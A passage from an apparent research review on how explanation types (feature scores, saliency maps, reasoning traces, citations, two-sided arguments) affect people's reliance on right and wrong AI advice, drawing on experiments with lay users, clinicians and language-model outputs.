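This is some of the best evidence that the effect of an explanation type depends on the task. It does not prove that knowledge caused the difference, because predicting crime and identifying forests differ in many other ways, and expertise was not randomly assigned. Feeling knowledgeable about crime also doesn't mean people can predict it well. A stronger test would teach half the participants about forests and then give everyone the same cases.

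The information people have about a case may matter too. In a study by Röber and colleagues, interval counterfactuals raised reliance only when people could see all the details of a house. People may have accepted more right predictions, more wrong ones or both, so the increase does not show that their reliance became more appropriate.

### Preferred explanations and better decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the nutrition task to test whether designers can choose between explanation types based on users' ratings or proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's output. Neither predicted how well people made actual decisions with the AI, so someone may prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another.

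Bansal and colleagues saw the same discrepancy when they replaced the program's highlights with phrases chosen by a human. Among people shown adaptive explanations of beer reviews, 53% found the human-chosen phrases useful and 38% the automatic ones, compared with 50% and 40% for book reviews. Yet the human-chosen phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions in either task. The researchers did not plan to test these ratings statistically, so the figures are only suggestive, but the lack of improvement in decisions is clear enough to rule out choosing an explanation by ratings alone.

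Training and experience do not necessarily lead people to trust a system appropriately. Mehrotra, in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive-policing system on lay people and retired police officers. The combined format raised the officers' self-reported trust but did not improve their decisions, and no format produced appropriate trust.

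### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have proposed three main accounts of why explanations fail to prevent overreliance. According to the competence account, people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains.

According to the effort account, people can often catch an AI's mistakes but don't think it's worth the work. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and checking the explanation was easier than finding the route. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, made people think before they could accept the advice, for example by having them decide first. This reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations,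 but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Fok and Weld's verifiability account (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) attributes the problem to the explanation rather than the reader. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but give people no way to check whether the answer is right. A doctor can read every feature score carefully and still not know whether the patient will develop heart disease.

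The accounts make different predictions about which types of explanation should help.

| Account | Prediction about explanation types |
|---|---|
| Competence | Any type raises acceptance of right and wrong advice, even if it contains no useful information |
| Effort | A type helps if checking it takes less work than solving the case, especially when mistakes are costly |
| Verifiability | A type helps only if it contains something that supports or contradicts the answer, however carefully people read it |

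In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighting random words raised acceptance roughly half as much as highlighting the words that mattered. The mere presence of an explanation could therefore produce about half of the effect, which fits the competence account.

Other results show that people do respond to the content of explanations. In the video study by Nourani and colleagues, explanations taken from other questions lowered agreement with the system, whereas the competence account predicts a rise. But people in that study could see that the explanations were irrelevant, so the competence account may describe what people do when they cannot judge an explanation.

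Participants' descriptions of what they did support the effort account. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 42% of participants who saw explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. About 9% used the highlights to read faster, which saves effort but makes it easier to miss a negative ending to a review that begins with praise. Hardly anyone reported checking the arguments about the law school questions, which took the most work to check. People do not always know or report how they make decisions, so these figures probably miss some checking.

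*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, suggests that people are more likely to check the evidence when they doubt the AI. Participants judged claims with access to an AI's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Trust explained only about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of evidence. It is also unclear whether distrust led people to check the evidence or whether checking it exposed mistakes that lowered their trust.

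Effort alone cannot explain why explanations helped in some tasks but not others. In the beer review task, Bansal and colleagues paid an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by always following an AI that was 84% accurate. People therefore had a financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes, but the explanations still made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers did not vary the bonus, so their results don't show whether a larger one would have helped.

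The verifiability account best explains the differences between types and tasks. Feature contribution helped when people predicted reoffending, where they had some idea of which facts should matter. It helped little when they predicted tree types, where most had no such idea. A rejected loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what to change, but not whether the decision was right, even if a higher income would have reversed it. The book-review result also fits, because people could recognise many of the AI's mistakes without help. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights overlooked a large price error. This fits too, because the weights showed how the model had calculated the price but not that the apartment was unusual.

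The verifiability account predicts that examples of similar past cases will help people more than feature scores, because they provide evidence that does not depend on the AI's reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two types of explanation in two prediction tasks and had participants think aloud. Examples led to better decisions than feature scores, which increased overreliance. People overrode the AI when their intuitions about the outcome, the important features or the AI's limits gave them reason to, and examples gave them more such reasons.

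In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, showing people two similar reviews raised their acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts by about 10 points. People who cannot tell genuine reviews from fake ones probably cannot judge which similarities matter either. People can therefore verify an example only if they can compare it with the case.

The accounts are compatible, and an invented example shows how effort and verifiability combine. Suppose 30% of people read an explanation closely, and close reading exposes 20% of the AI's mistakes. The explanation then exposes 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the mistakes people encounter. If everyone had to read it closely, it would expose 20%. A more verifiable explanation that exposed 80% of mistakes to close readers would expose 24% overall if the same 30% of people read it closely, and 80% if everyone did. Making people think first therefore helps little when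 they are given feature scores they can't check, and evidence they can check helps only if they open it.

### The dispute over appropriate reliance

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than 40 authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call the idea that explanations can set trust at the right level a false assumption. They cite evidence that people read explanations as "a general signal of competence", and that people dealing with wrong predictions did best in the conditions they trusted least. They argue that even users who examine an explanation closely face a problem, because explanations of complex models are usually approximations and tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where people would most need help.

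The paper presents this second problem as a dilemma. If an explanation matched a model completely, the model would already be understandable and need no separate explanation. If the match is incomplete, people need another explanation of how the first one differs from the model, then another for that one, without end. The paper therefore recommends that experts test and certify AI systems, and that designers add safeguards such as asking users why a recommendation might be wrong. Its criticism applies to explanations added to complex models, not to small decision trees that people can read directly.

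The dilemma proves less than the paper claims. An incomplete explanation can be useful without a second one if people can compare it with something they know. LIME only roughly explained the classifier that sorted messages about religion, but the word "Posting" was enough to reveal that something was wrong. This example shows only that partial explanations can work, since they can also mislead, as in the case of the disguised bail model.

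The evidence on people's behaviour is the stronger part of the argument, but it does not support a general claim that explanations cannot improve people's judgement of advice. Explanations that merely show what influenced an output often increase overreliance, but other kinds have helped in experiments, including those with hard mazes and past examples. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found more appropriate switching when explanations cited specific evidence from the question. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed people only the parts of a model's reasoning that they, or a panel of similar users, would consider relevant. This reduced overreliance and improved decisions, although some of the benefit seemed to come from letting people contribute their own input.

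These successes do not depend on an accurate account of the model's reasoning. A reader can follow a quotation to its source and check whether it supports the answer, even if the AI reached that answer another way. This supports one of the paper's main claims, that people can use a system well by verifying its output without understanding how it works. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, since Afroogh and colleagues would probably call this check verification, while other researchers would call the quotation an explanation.

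There is still a practical disagreement about who should check the model. Expert certification, like a stated accuracy figure, doesn't show a doctor which answers are wrong. A certified model that is right 84% of the time will still give her eight wrong answers in every 50. Experts could verify each answer before she sees it, but if they can do that quickly and reliably, she hardly needs the model. If they can't, she still needs a way to find the wrong answers herself.

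An experiment could settle more of the dispute by giving people the same right and wrong advice, with explanations of equal length and similar wording. Half the explanations would cite evidence that people could check, and half would describe only the inputs that influenced the model. For each kind of explanation, some people would have to make their own decision before seeing the advice. If the competence account is right, both kinds of explanation should raise acceptance of wrong advice. If verifiability matters most, only the evidence should help people reject wrong advice, and deciding first should increase that advantage.

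## Experiments with clinicians

Unlike most online participants, clinicians can check an AI's advice against their own training, but explanations still have not reliably protected them from wrong advice. In two chest X-ray experiments published in 2024, the type of explanation affected how accurately doctors diagnosed, but the doctors' preferences and ratings poorly predicted which type helped. Experiments from 2026 give little reason to revise these conclusions.

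### Text, saliency maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) tested explanations on 85 doctors and medical students. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but few were specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to disagree with an AI but might still want its help. Each participant read 80 X-rays. With each one, they saw a note about the patient and one finding the AI suggested, such as pneumonia, and judged whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI, a neural network trained on hospital X-rays and reports, was right in 70% of the cases, according to three expert radiologists.

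Participants read 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a natural-language explanation, and 20 with both, in random order. The network was trained on real radiology reports, so its explanations described the evidence for a finding much as a radiologist would. The researchers told participants they were working with four different AI models, although the same network gave all the advice. Afterwards, participants ranked the four supposed models.

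| Shown with the advice | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% | 2% | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 40% | 9% | 43.1 |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 14% | 48% | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 7% | 41% | 39.6 |

Participants also believed that the saliency-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model. Both models gave the same advice, so the explanations had changed how accurate participants thought the models were.

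When the advice was wrong, the popular text explanations did the most harm. Participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the combination. Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so total accuracy again did not show the difference in overreliance.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a text explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% otherwise. Kayser and colleagues suggest that confident, human-sounding language leads people to trust the advice too much. They did not vary the tone of the text, so its content could also explain the higher agreement.

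### Correct explanations of wrong advice

The three radiologists also scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for factual correctness, meaning how much of its information was clinically true. This is different from faithfulness. A factually correct explanation can still support a wrong diagnosis. For example, an AI might diagnose pneumonia and explain that the base of the left lung looks cloudy, when the cloudiness is real but comes from fluid around the lung.

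Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score, which gave four combinations with the advice.

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing: errors in the explanation give the mistake away | Misleading: true details make the wrong finding believable |
| Right advice | Confusing: errors in the explanation cast doubt on a good answer | Convincing: true details support a good answer |

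In the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, accuracy was highest when text was combined with a saliency map. With text alone, the estimated accuracy from the study's statistical model was 76.5%. The published differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a saliency map and 84% with both. The combination's benefit in these cases remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, although some of the study's other effects did not.

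Kayser and colleagues think that participants combined information from the text and the map. The text can name the evidence while the map shows where the network reacted, so there would be reason for doubt if the text described the right lung but the map highlighted the left. The experiment did not test this mechanism directly. The result is unlikely to come from participants studying the X-rays for longer, because they spent almost the same time on the combination as on text alone.

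In the misleading and confusing cases, where explanations were mismatched, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with saliency maps and by 3.9 with the combination, although the second drop narrowly missed significance. With text, participants in misleading cases were about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation. In confusing cases, however, decisions were about 6 points better with text than with the other explanations, because participants stuck with the right advice despite its poor explanation. They seem to have paid less attention to errors in text than to errors in a picture.

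Better explanations can therefore make an AI system more dangerous if its diagnoses do not also improve. A doctor cannot tell in advance whether a well-founded explanation is convincing or misleading, so she benefits only if the AI's explanations tend to be wrong when its diagnoses are. This was true in the study, but the researchers chose cases to cover all levels of correctness, so the results do not show how often each combination of diagnosis and explanation quality would occur in a hospital.

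### Marked regions or a prototype image

Another experiment, run in the United States in 2022 and published in 2024, compared two visual explanations. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with help from ChestAId, a fictitious AI system that the researchers described as comparable to experts. Radiologists had written its advice and prepared its explanations by hand. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

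Physicians examined the X-ray before they saw the AI's advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a prototype (a typical X-ray of the suggested condition from another patient) with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

| | Marked regions | Prototype image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
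| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the advice was right, physicians made significantly more correct diagnoses with marked regions than with prototypes. Without two of the eight X-rays, this difference shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. For a broken rib, 64% of physicians were correct with marked regions and 46% with a prototype. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A box around a small fracture shows physicians where to look, which a picture of someone else's fracture cannot do, so the marked regions may have helped more by directing attention than by giving reasons for the advice.

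The difference on wrong advice could easily be chance. It is based on groups of 191 and 238 decisions, which should give standard errors of about three percentage points, so the published standard errors of about one point look too small. Either type of explanation could be several points better at protecting physicians from mistakes without the experiment detecting it.

The physicians did not notice any of this. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they rated the advice, on a scale from −4 to 4, or in how confident they were in their diagnoses.

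The researchers suggest that marked regions work by increasing what they call simple trust, or reliance without verification. They measure it by how far a physician's diagnosis agrees with or departs from the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. In simplified form, a physician who agrees completely after 10 seconds scores 100 / 10 = 10, and one who agrees completely after 40 seconds scores 2.5. One who departs completely after 20 seconds scores −5. Simple trust was higher with marked regions than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong.

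However, physicians can agree quickly without trusting the AI blindly, for example when they have already spotted the pneumonia themselves. Comparing two X-rays also takes longer than looking at a marked region, which lowers the score for prototypes even if physicians trust both types of explanation equally. Marked regions made agreement faster, but this doesn't establish that physicians skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

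The researchers call the marked regions local and the prototypes global, but a prototype differs greatly from a global explanation such as Mr Bender's full decision tree, which also covers other patients. A typical image of pneumonia does not show a physician which features the AI compares, how similar an X-ray has to be, or what the AI will conclude about the next patient. Each prototype also came with one output and changed with the diagnosis, so it is closer to a local explanation by example. The experiment is evidence that physicians did better with marked regions than with examples, but it provides little evidence about local and global explanations in general.

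### Comparing the two experiments

The two experiments used different kinds of visual marks on the X-ray, which may explain why the marks were the least popular aid in one and the more effective aid in the other. Kayser and colleagues used heatmaps that a program had calculated from a real network, including their inaccuracies, while radiologists drew ChestAId's boxes around the relevant anatomy. Most working systems probably can't produce visual explanations as good as the radiologists' boxes.

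| | Text and saliency maps | Marked regions and prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 doctors and students, mostly not radiologists | 220 physicians, 60% radiologists |
| Explanations seen by each person | All four conditions | Only one type |
| Group with no explanation | Yes | No |
| Share of wrong advice | 30% | 25% |
| Answer required | Whether one finding is present | A full diagnosis |

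The ChestAId experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether marked regions helped, prototypes hurt, or both. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, rejecting a wrong finding was usually enough to answer correctly. ChestAId's users still had to find the right diagnosis themselves, so it is less surprising that only about a quarter did.

The effect of the explanation type also depended on expertise. When ChestAId's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with marked regions than with prototypes only if ChestAId's stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. At high confidence, the boxes marking the regions were also tighter and the prototypes more typical, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stated percentage from the effect of clearer explanations.

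### Heatmaps that expose a biased model

If an explanation shows that an AI is using an irrelevant feature, a clinician should be able to disregard the AI's advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

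According to The Hospitalist, participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the areas the model used. For the biased model, these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age.

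| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. In one example that Michigan Engineering published, the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs of a patient without pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

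Revealing explanations like this helped participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because the margin of error for the Michigan heatmaps runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. But the Michigan clinicians also had to make a harder inference. They had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

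A global explanation could have described the bias in one rule: "If the patient is 80 or older, pneumonia is likely." The experiment did not include one, so it is unknown whether it would have restored the clinicians' accuracy.

### Reasoning, citations and combined formats in 2026

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of the formats or to no AI help. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a brief description and one or more scans, typing each answer in their own words.

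| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The accuracy and adherence figures for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis, and the ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning led to a significant gain over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with ranked lists, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with a bare diagnosis.

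GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the group shown the reasoning received better advice. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI made the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness did favour reasoning. It is therefore uncertain how much the explanation itself helped.

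Citations are a kind of explanation that physicians can check, but physicians may still accept wrong advice when a cited source seems to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers from 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When at least one cited source seemed to support the model's answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when there was such a source, compared with 92% without one.

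Physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded by the answer may have judged more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, the result suggests that checkable evidence does not always prevent overreliance. A real source that appears to support a wrong answer resembles the misleading explanations in the X-ray experiment, and checking that the source exists does not expose the error.

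Participants in Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, again liked explanations that combined a picture with text. The 33 participants, 15% of them medical students, rated chest X-ray diagnoses from an AI on a scale from 1 to 5, with eight types of explanation and with none. A box on the X-ray with a written report scored 4.18 for understandability, compared with 3.70 for a report alone, 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for a heatmap alone. Yet participants accepted about half of the AI's false diagnoses across all the methods. Even with the top-rated combination, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each person saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per method, so these figures depend heavily on the difficulty of individual X-rays.

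In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues compared explanation types for patient records instead of images. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a neural network had rated as likely to deteriorate within 24 hours, with a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule for each. The clinicians rated how strongly they agreed that each type had increased their trust in the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. Feature attributions scored highest (0.54), followed by counterfactuals (0.37) and rules (0.30).

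Feature attributions also led to the most changes in participants' lists of the five most important features for each patient. That task suited feature attributions, which are themselves ranked lists of features. The researchers had also added to them any features that appeared in the other two explanations, so the feature attributions contained more information. All five patients had a high-risk rating, and the experiment did not test wrong advice. Brown and colleagues recommend feature attributions as the main type of explanation in clinical systems, but their results show which type clinicians value, not which makes patients safer.

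### How typical these results are

Reviews of healthcare studies also find that clinicians rate explanations favourably, but that evidence on how explanations affect their responses to wrong advice is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table counts only studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

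| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection from wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The studies had a median of only 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as at high risk of bias. The larger and better-controlled studies tended to have less favourable results. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. In another, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses reduced accuracy. The reviewers also describe a separate experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor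 heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples, including counterfactual images and similar past cases, look more promising than heatmaps. The evidence for this is thin. The largest supporting study had 118 participants, but they were not experts. The two studies that found protection from wrong advice had 10 and 16 clinicians, and they also changed how people received the advice, for instance by presenting evidence both for and against a diagnosis. ChestAId's prototypes had weaker results, which is another reason for caution.

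Studies beyond medical imaging also have mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

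Only four of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed explicitly compared several explanation methods. The two chest X-ray experiments from 2024 are therefore unusually informative, but few comparable results exist to confirm their findings.

### Simulated patients and frequent mistakes

In all these experiments, clinicians worked on selected or invented cases, and no real patient's treatment depended on their decisions. A doctor treating a real patient might check advice more carefully, or might have less time to do so. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) came closer to clinical practice. Intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and drugs for six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Even in this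 setting, according to Ud Din and colleagues, physicians did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Each participant saw few AI mistakes, only two with ChestAId and about six per condition in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, so estimates for wrong advice are imprecise. Yet a quarter to a third of the advice was wrong, more than a hospital would want from a working system. Doctors using a system that rarely makes errors may stop looking for them.

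Users who trust an AI also score higher on total accuracy when it is rarely wrong, so text explanations could outperform the combination with a more accurate system. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does, but accuracy scores count a missed case of pneumonia and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally.

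## Experiments with language models explaining their own answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In experiments, these explanations made people more confident and more willing to accept the answer. In one experiment, readers rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones. People rejected more wrong answers when they could open sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, and perhaps also when it included arguments against the answer. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025 and used models that newer ones have surpassed. An experiment from 2026 added reasoning traces.

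### Traces, summaries and justifications

A reasoning trace is the text that some language models generate before their answer. Some products show users this text, some show a summary of it, and others show a justification written after the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested all three on science problems. One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2.

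| Explanation | What the reader saw for this problem |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Several hundred words, with the rule that simplifies the integral, a check that the rule applies, every step of the calculation and a comparison with the four options |
| Summary | The rule, followed by the result "after performing the necessary calculations" |
| One-sided justification | A tidy derivation like one in a textbook |
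| Two-sided explanation | A short derivation, then reasons why the answer might be wrong, such as a sign error that would lead to another option |

None of these is guaranteed to be faithful. Developers train reasoning models largely to reach right answers, which does not require the trace to record everything that influenced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models reached right answers after meaningless traces, and in which correct traces were only loosely related to correct answers. They also cite evidence that traces do not always match how a model reached its answer. A summary has the same weakness and can also leave out the step that went wrong. The summary in the example omits the calculation where a sign error would occur.

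A justification written afterwards need not reflect how the model found the answer. In this experiment, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. V3 was told to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The arguments against an answer can also be unrelated to how the model solved the problem. For the integral, they list possible mistakes, none of which R1 had made.

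### Five presentations of the same answers

Palod and colleagues wanted people to depend on the explanation, so they chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. One group saw only the AI's answer, and each of the others also saw one of the four explanations in the table above.

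Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were chosen at random. Participants earned a base payment of $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had a reason to read carefully.

The paper's main results give the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of all their judgements that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people rejected follows from these two figures:

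wrong answers rejected = 2 × correct judgements − right answers accepted

For the answer alone, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The results for the other groups are about 42% with a one-sided justification, 45% with the trace, 48% with the summary and 53% with arguments for and against. The paper also reports directly how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures differ slightly from the calculated ones. The next table uses the direct figures because the main results seem to leave out one participant from each of four of the five groups. Even the direct figures imply 24 people rather than 25 in two groups.

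| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Gap in points | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 42.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 21 | 40.9% |

Here too, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted measures how well they told the two apart. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability, and that traces and one-sided justifications persuaded people whether or not the answer was right, but their figures do not support this for traces. People shown a trace accepted many more right answers than people shown no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, and their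 gap was as large as that of the two-sided group.

Participants may have noticed when a trace was confused. After each judgement, they reported whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that 55% of the traces they found helpful led to correct answers, compared with 44% of the others. But participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided to reject the answer, so this is weak evidence that they recognised bad reasoning.

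Participants rated the trace as helpful in only 56.5% of responses, the lowest share for any explanation. Perceived understanding was highest for the one-sided justification, which they rated as helpful in 83% of responses, even though a different model had written it and could not have known how R1 found its answer.

The best presentation also depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were 90% accurate and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, participants with a trace would judge 0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0 = 72.1% of its answers correctly, and those with arguments for and against would judge 66.2% correctly. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a more accurate AI, which this calculation leaves out.

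### Whether the explanations created false trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that a person accepts. They write that traces and justifications significantly increased it compared with the answer alone. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer. The researchers suggest in a footnote that people in this group knew too little to judge the answer. That may be true, but every type of explanation still reduced false trust as the paper defines it.

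False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also fall when people accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, half of them right, people who saw only the answer would accept about 30 right and 27 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted answers would be wrong. People who also saw a one-sided justification would accept about 37 right and 29 wrong ones. Their false trust would be lower, at 44%, because they would accept more right answers too.

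A more limited claim is that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. In this experiment, only the one-sided justification had this effect, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. The margins of error (44% to 64% and 48% to 67%) mostly overlap, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's significance tests do not address this comparison. They compare every group with the two-sided group, and none compares a trace, a summary or a one-sided justification with the answer alone. Two of the results on judgements were significant:

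- People who saw only the answer judged fewer answers correctly than those who saw arguments for and against (p = 0.032).
- People who saw a one-sided justification accepted more wrong answers than those who saw arguments for and against (p = 0.017).

Both results favour two-sided explanations, but the researchers made 12 such comparisons and did not report correcting for the number of tests. In their simpler comparison of percentages, the margins of error for both differences include zero. No test found that two-sided explanations led to better judgements than traces. The experiment is therefore a reason to study two-sided explanations further, but only weak evidence that the other kinds do harm.

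Participants also said how well they could solve each problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with arguments for and against, compared with 47.4% with the answer alone. When people said they already knew the answer, their judgements were more often correct with the answer alone (80.0%) than with arguments for and against (61.5%). Perhaps the arguments against made some people doubt what they knew, but these last two figures come from small numbers of judgements.

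### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment gives better evidence that explanations increase acceptance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. In August 2024, the researchers tested how these features affected 308 adults in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

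The explanations gave facts supporting the answer, not accounts of how the model had reached it. The researchers produced them by giving ChatGPT either the right or the wrong answer and asking why that answer was correct. Some responses also had links to three web pages, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
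|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

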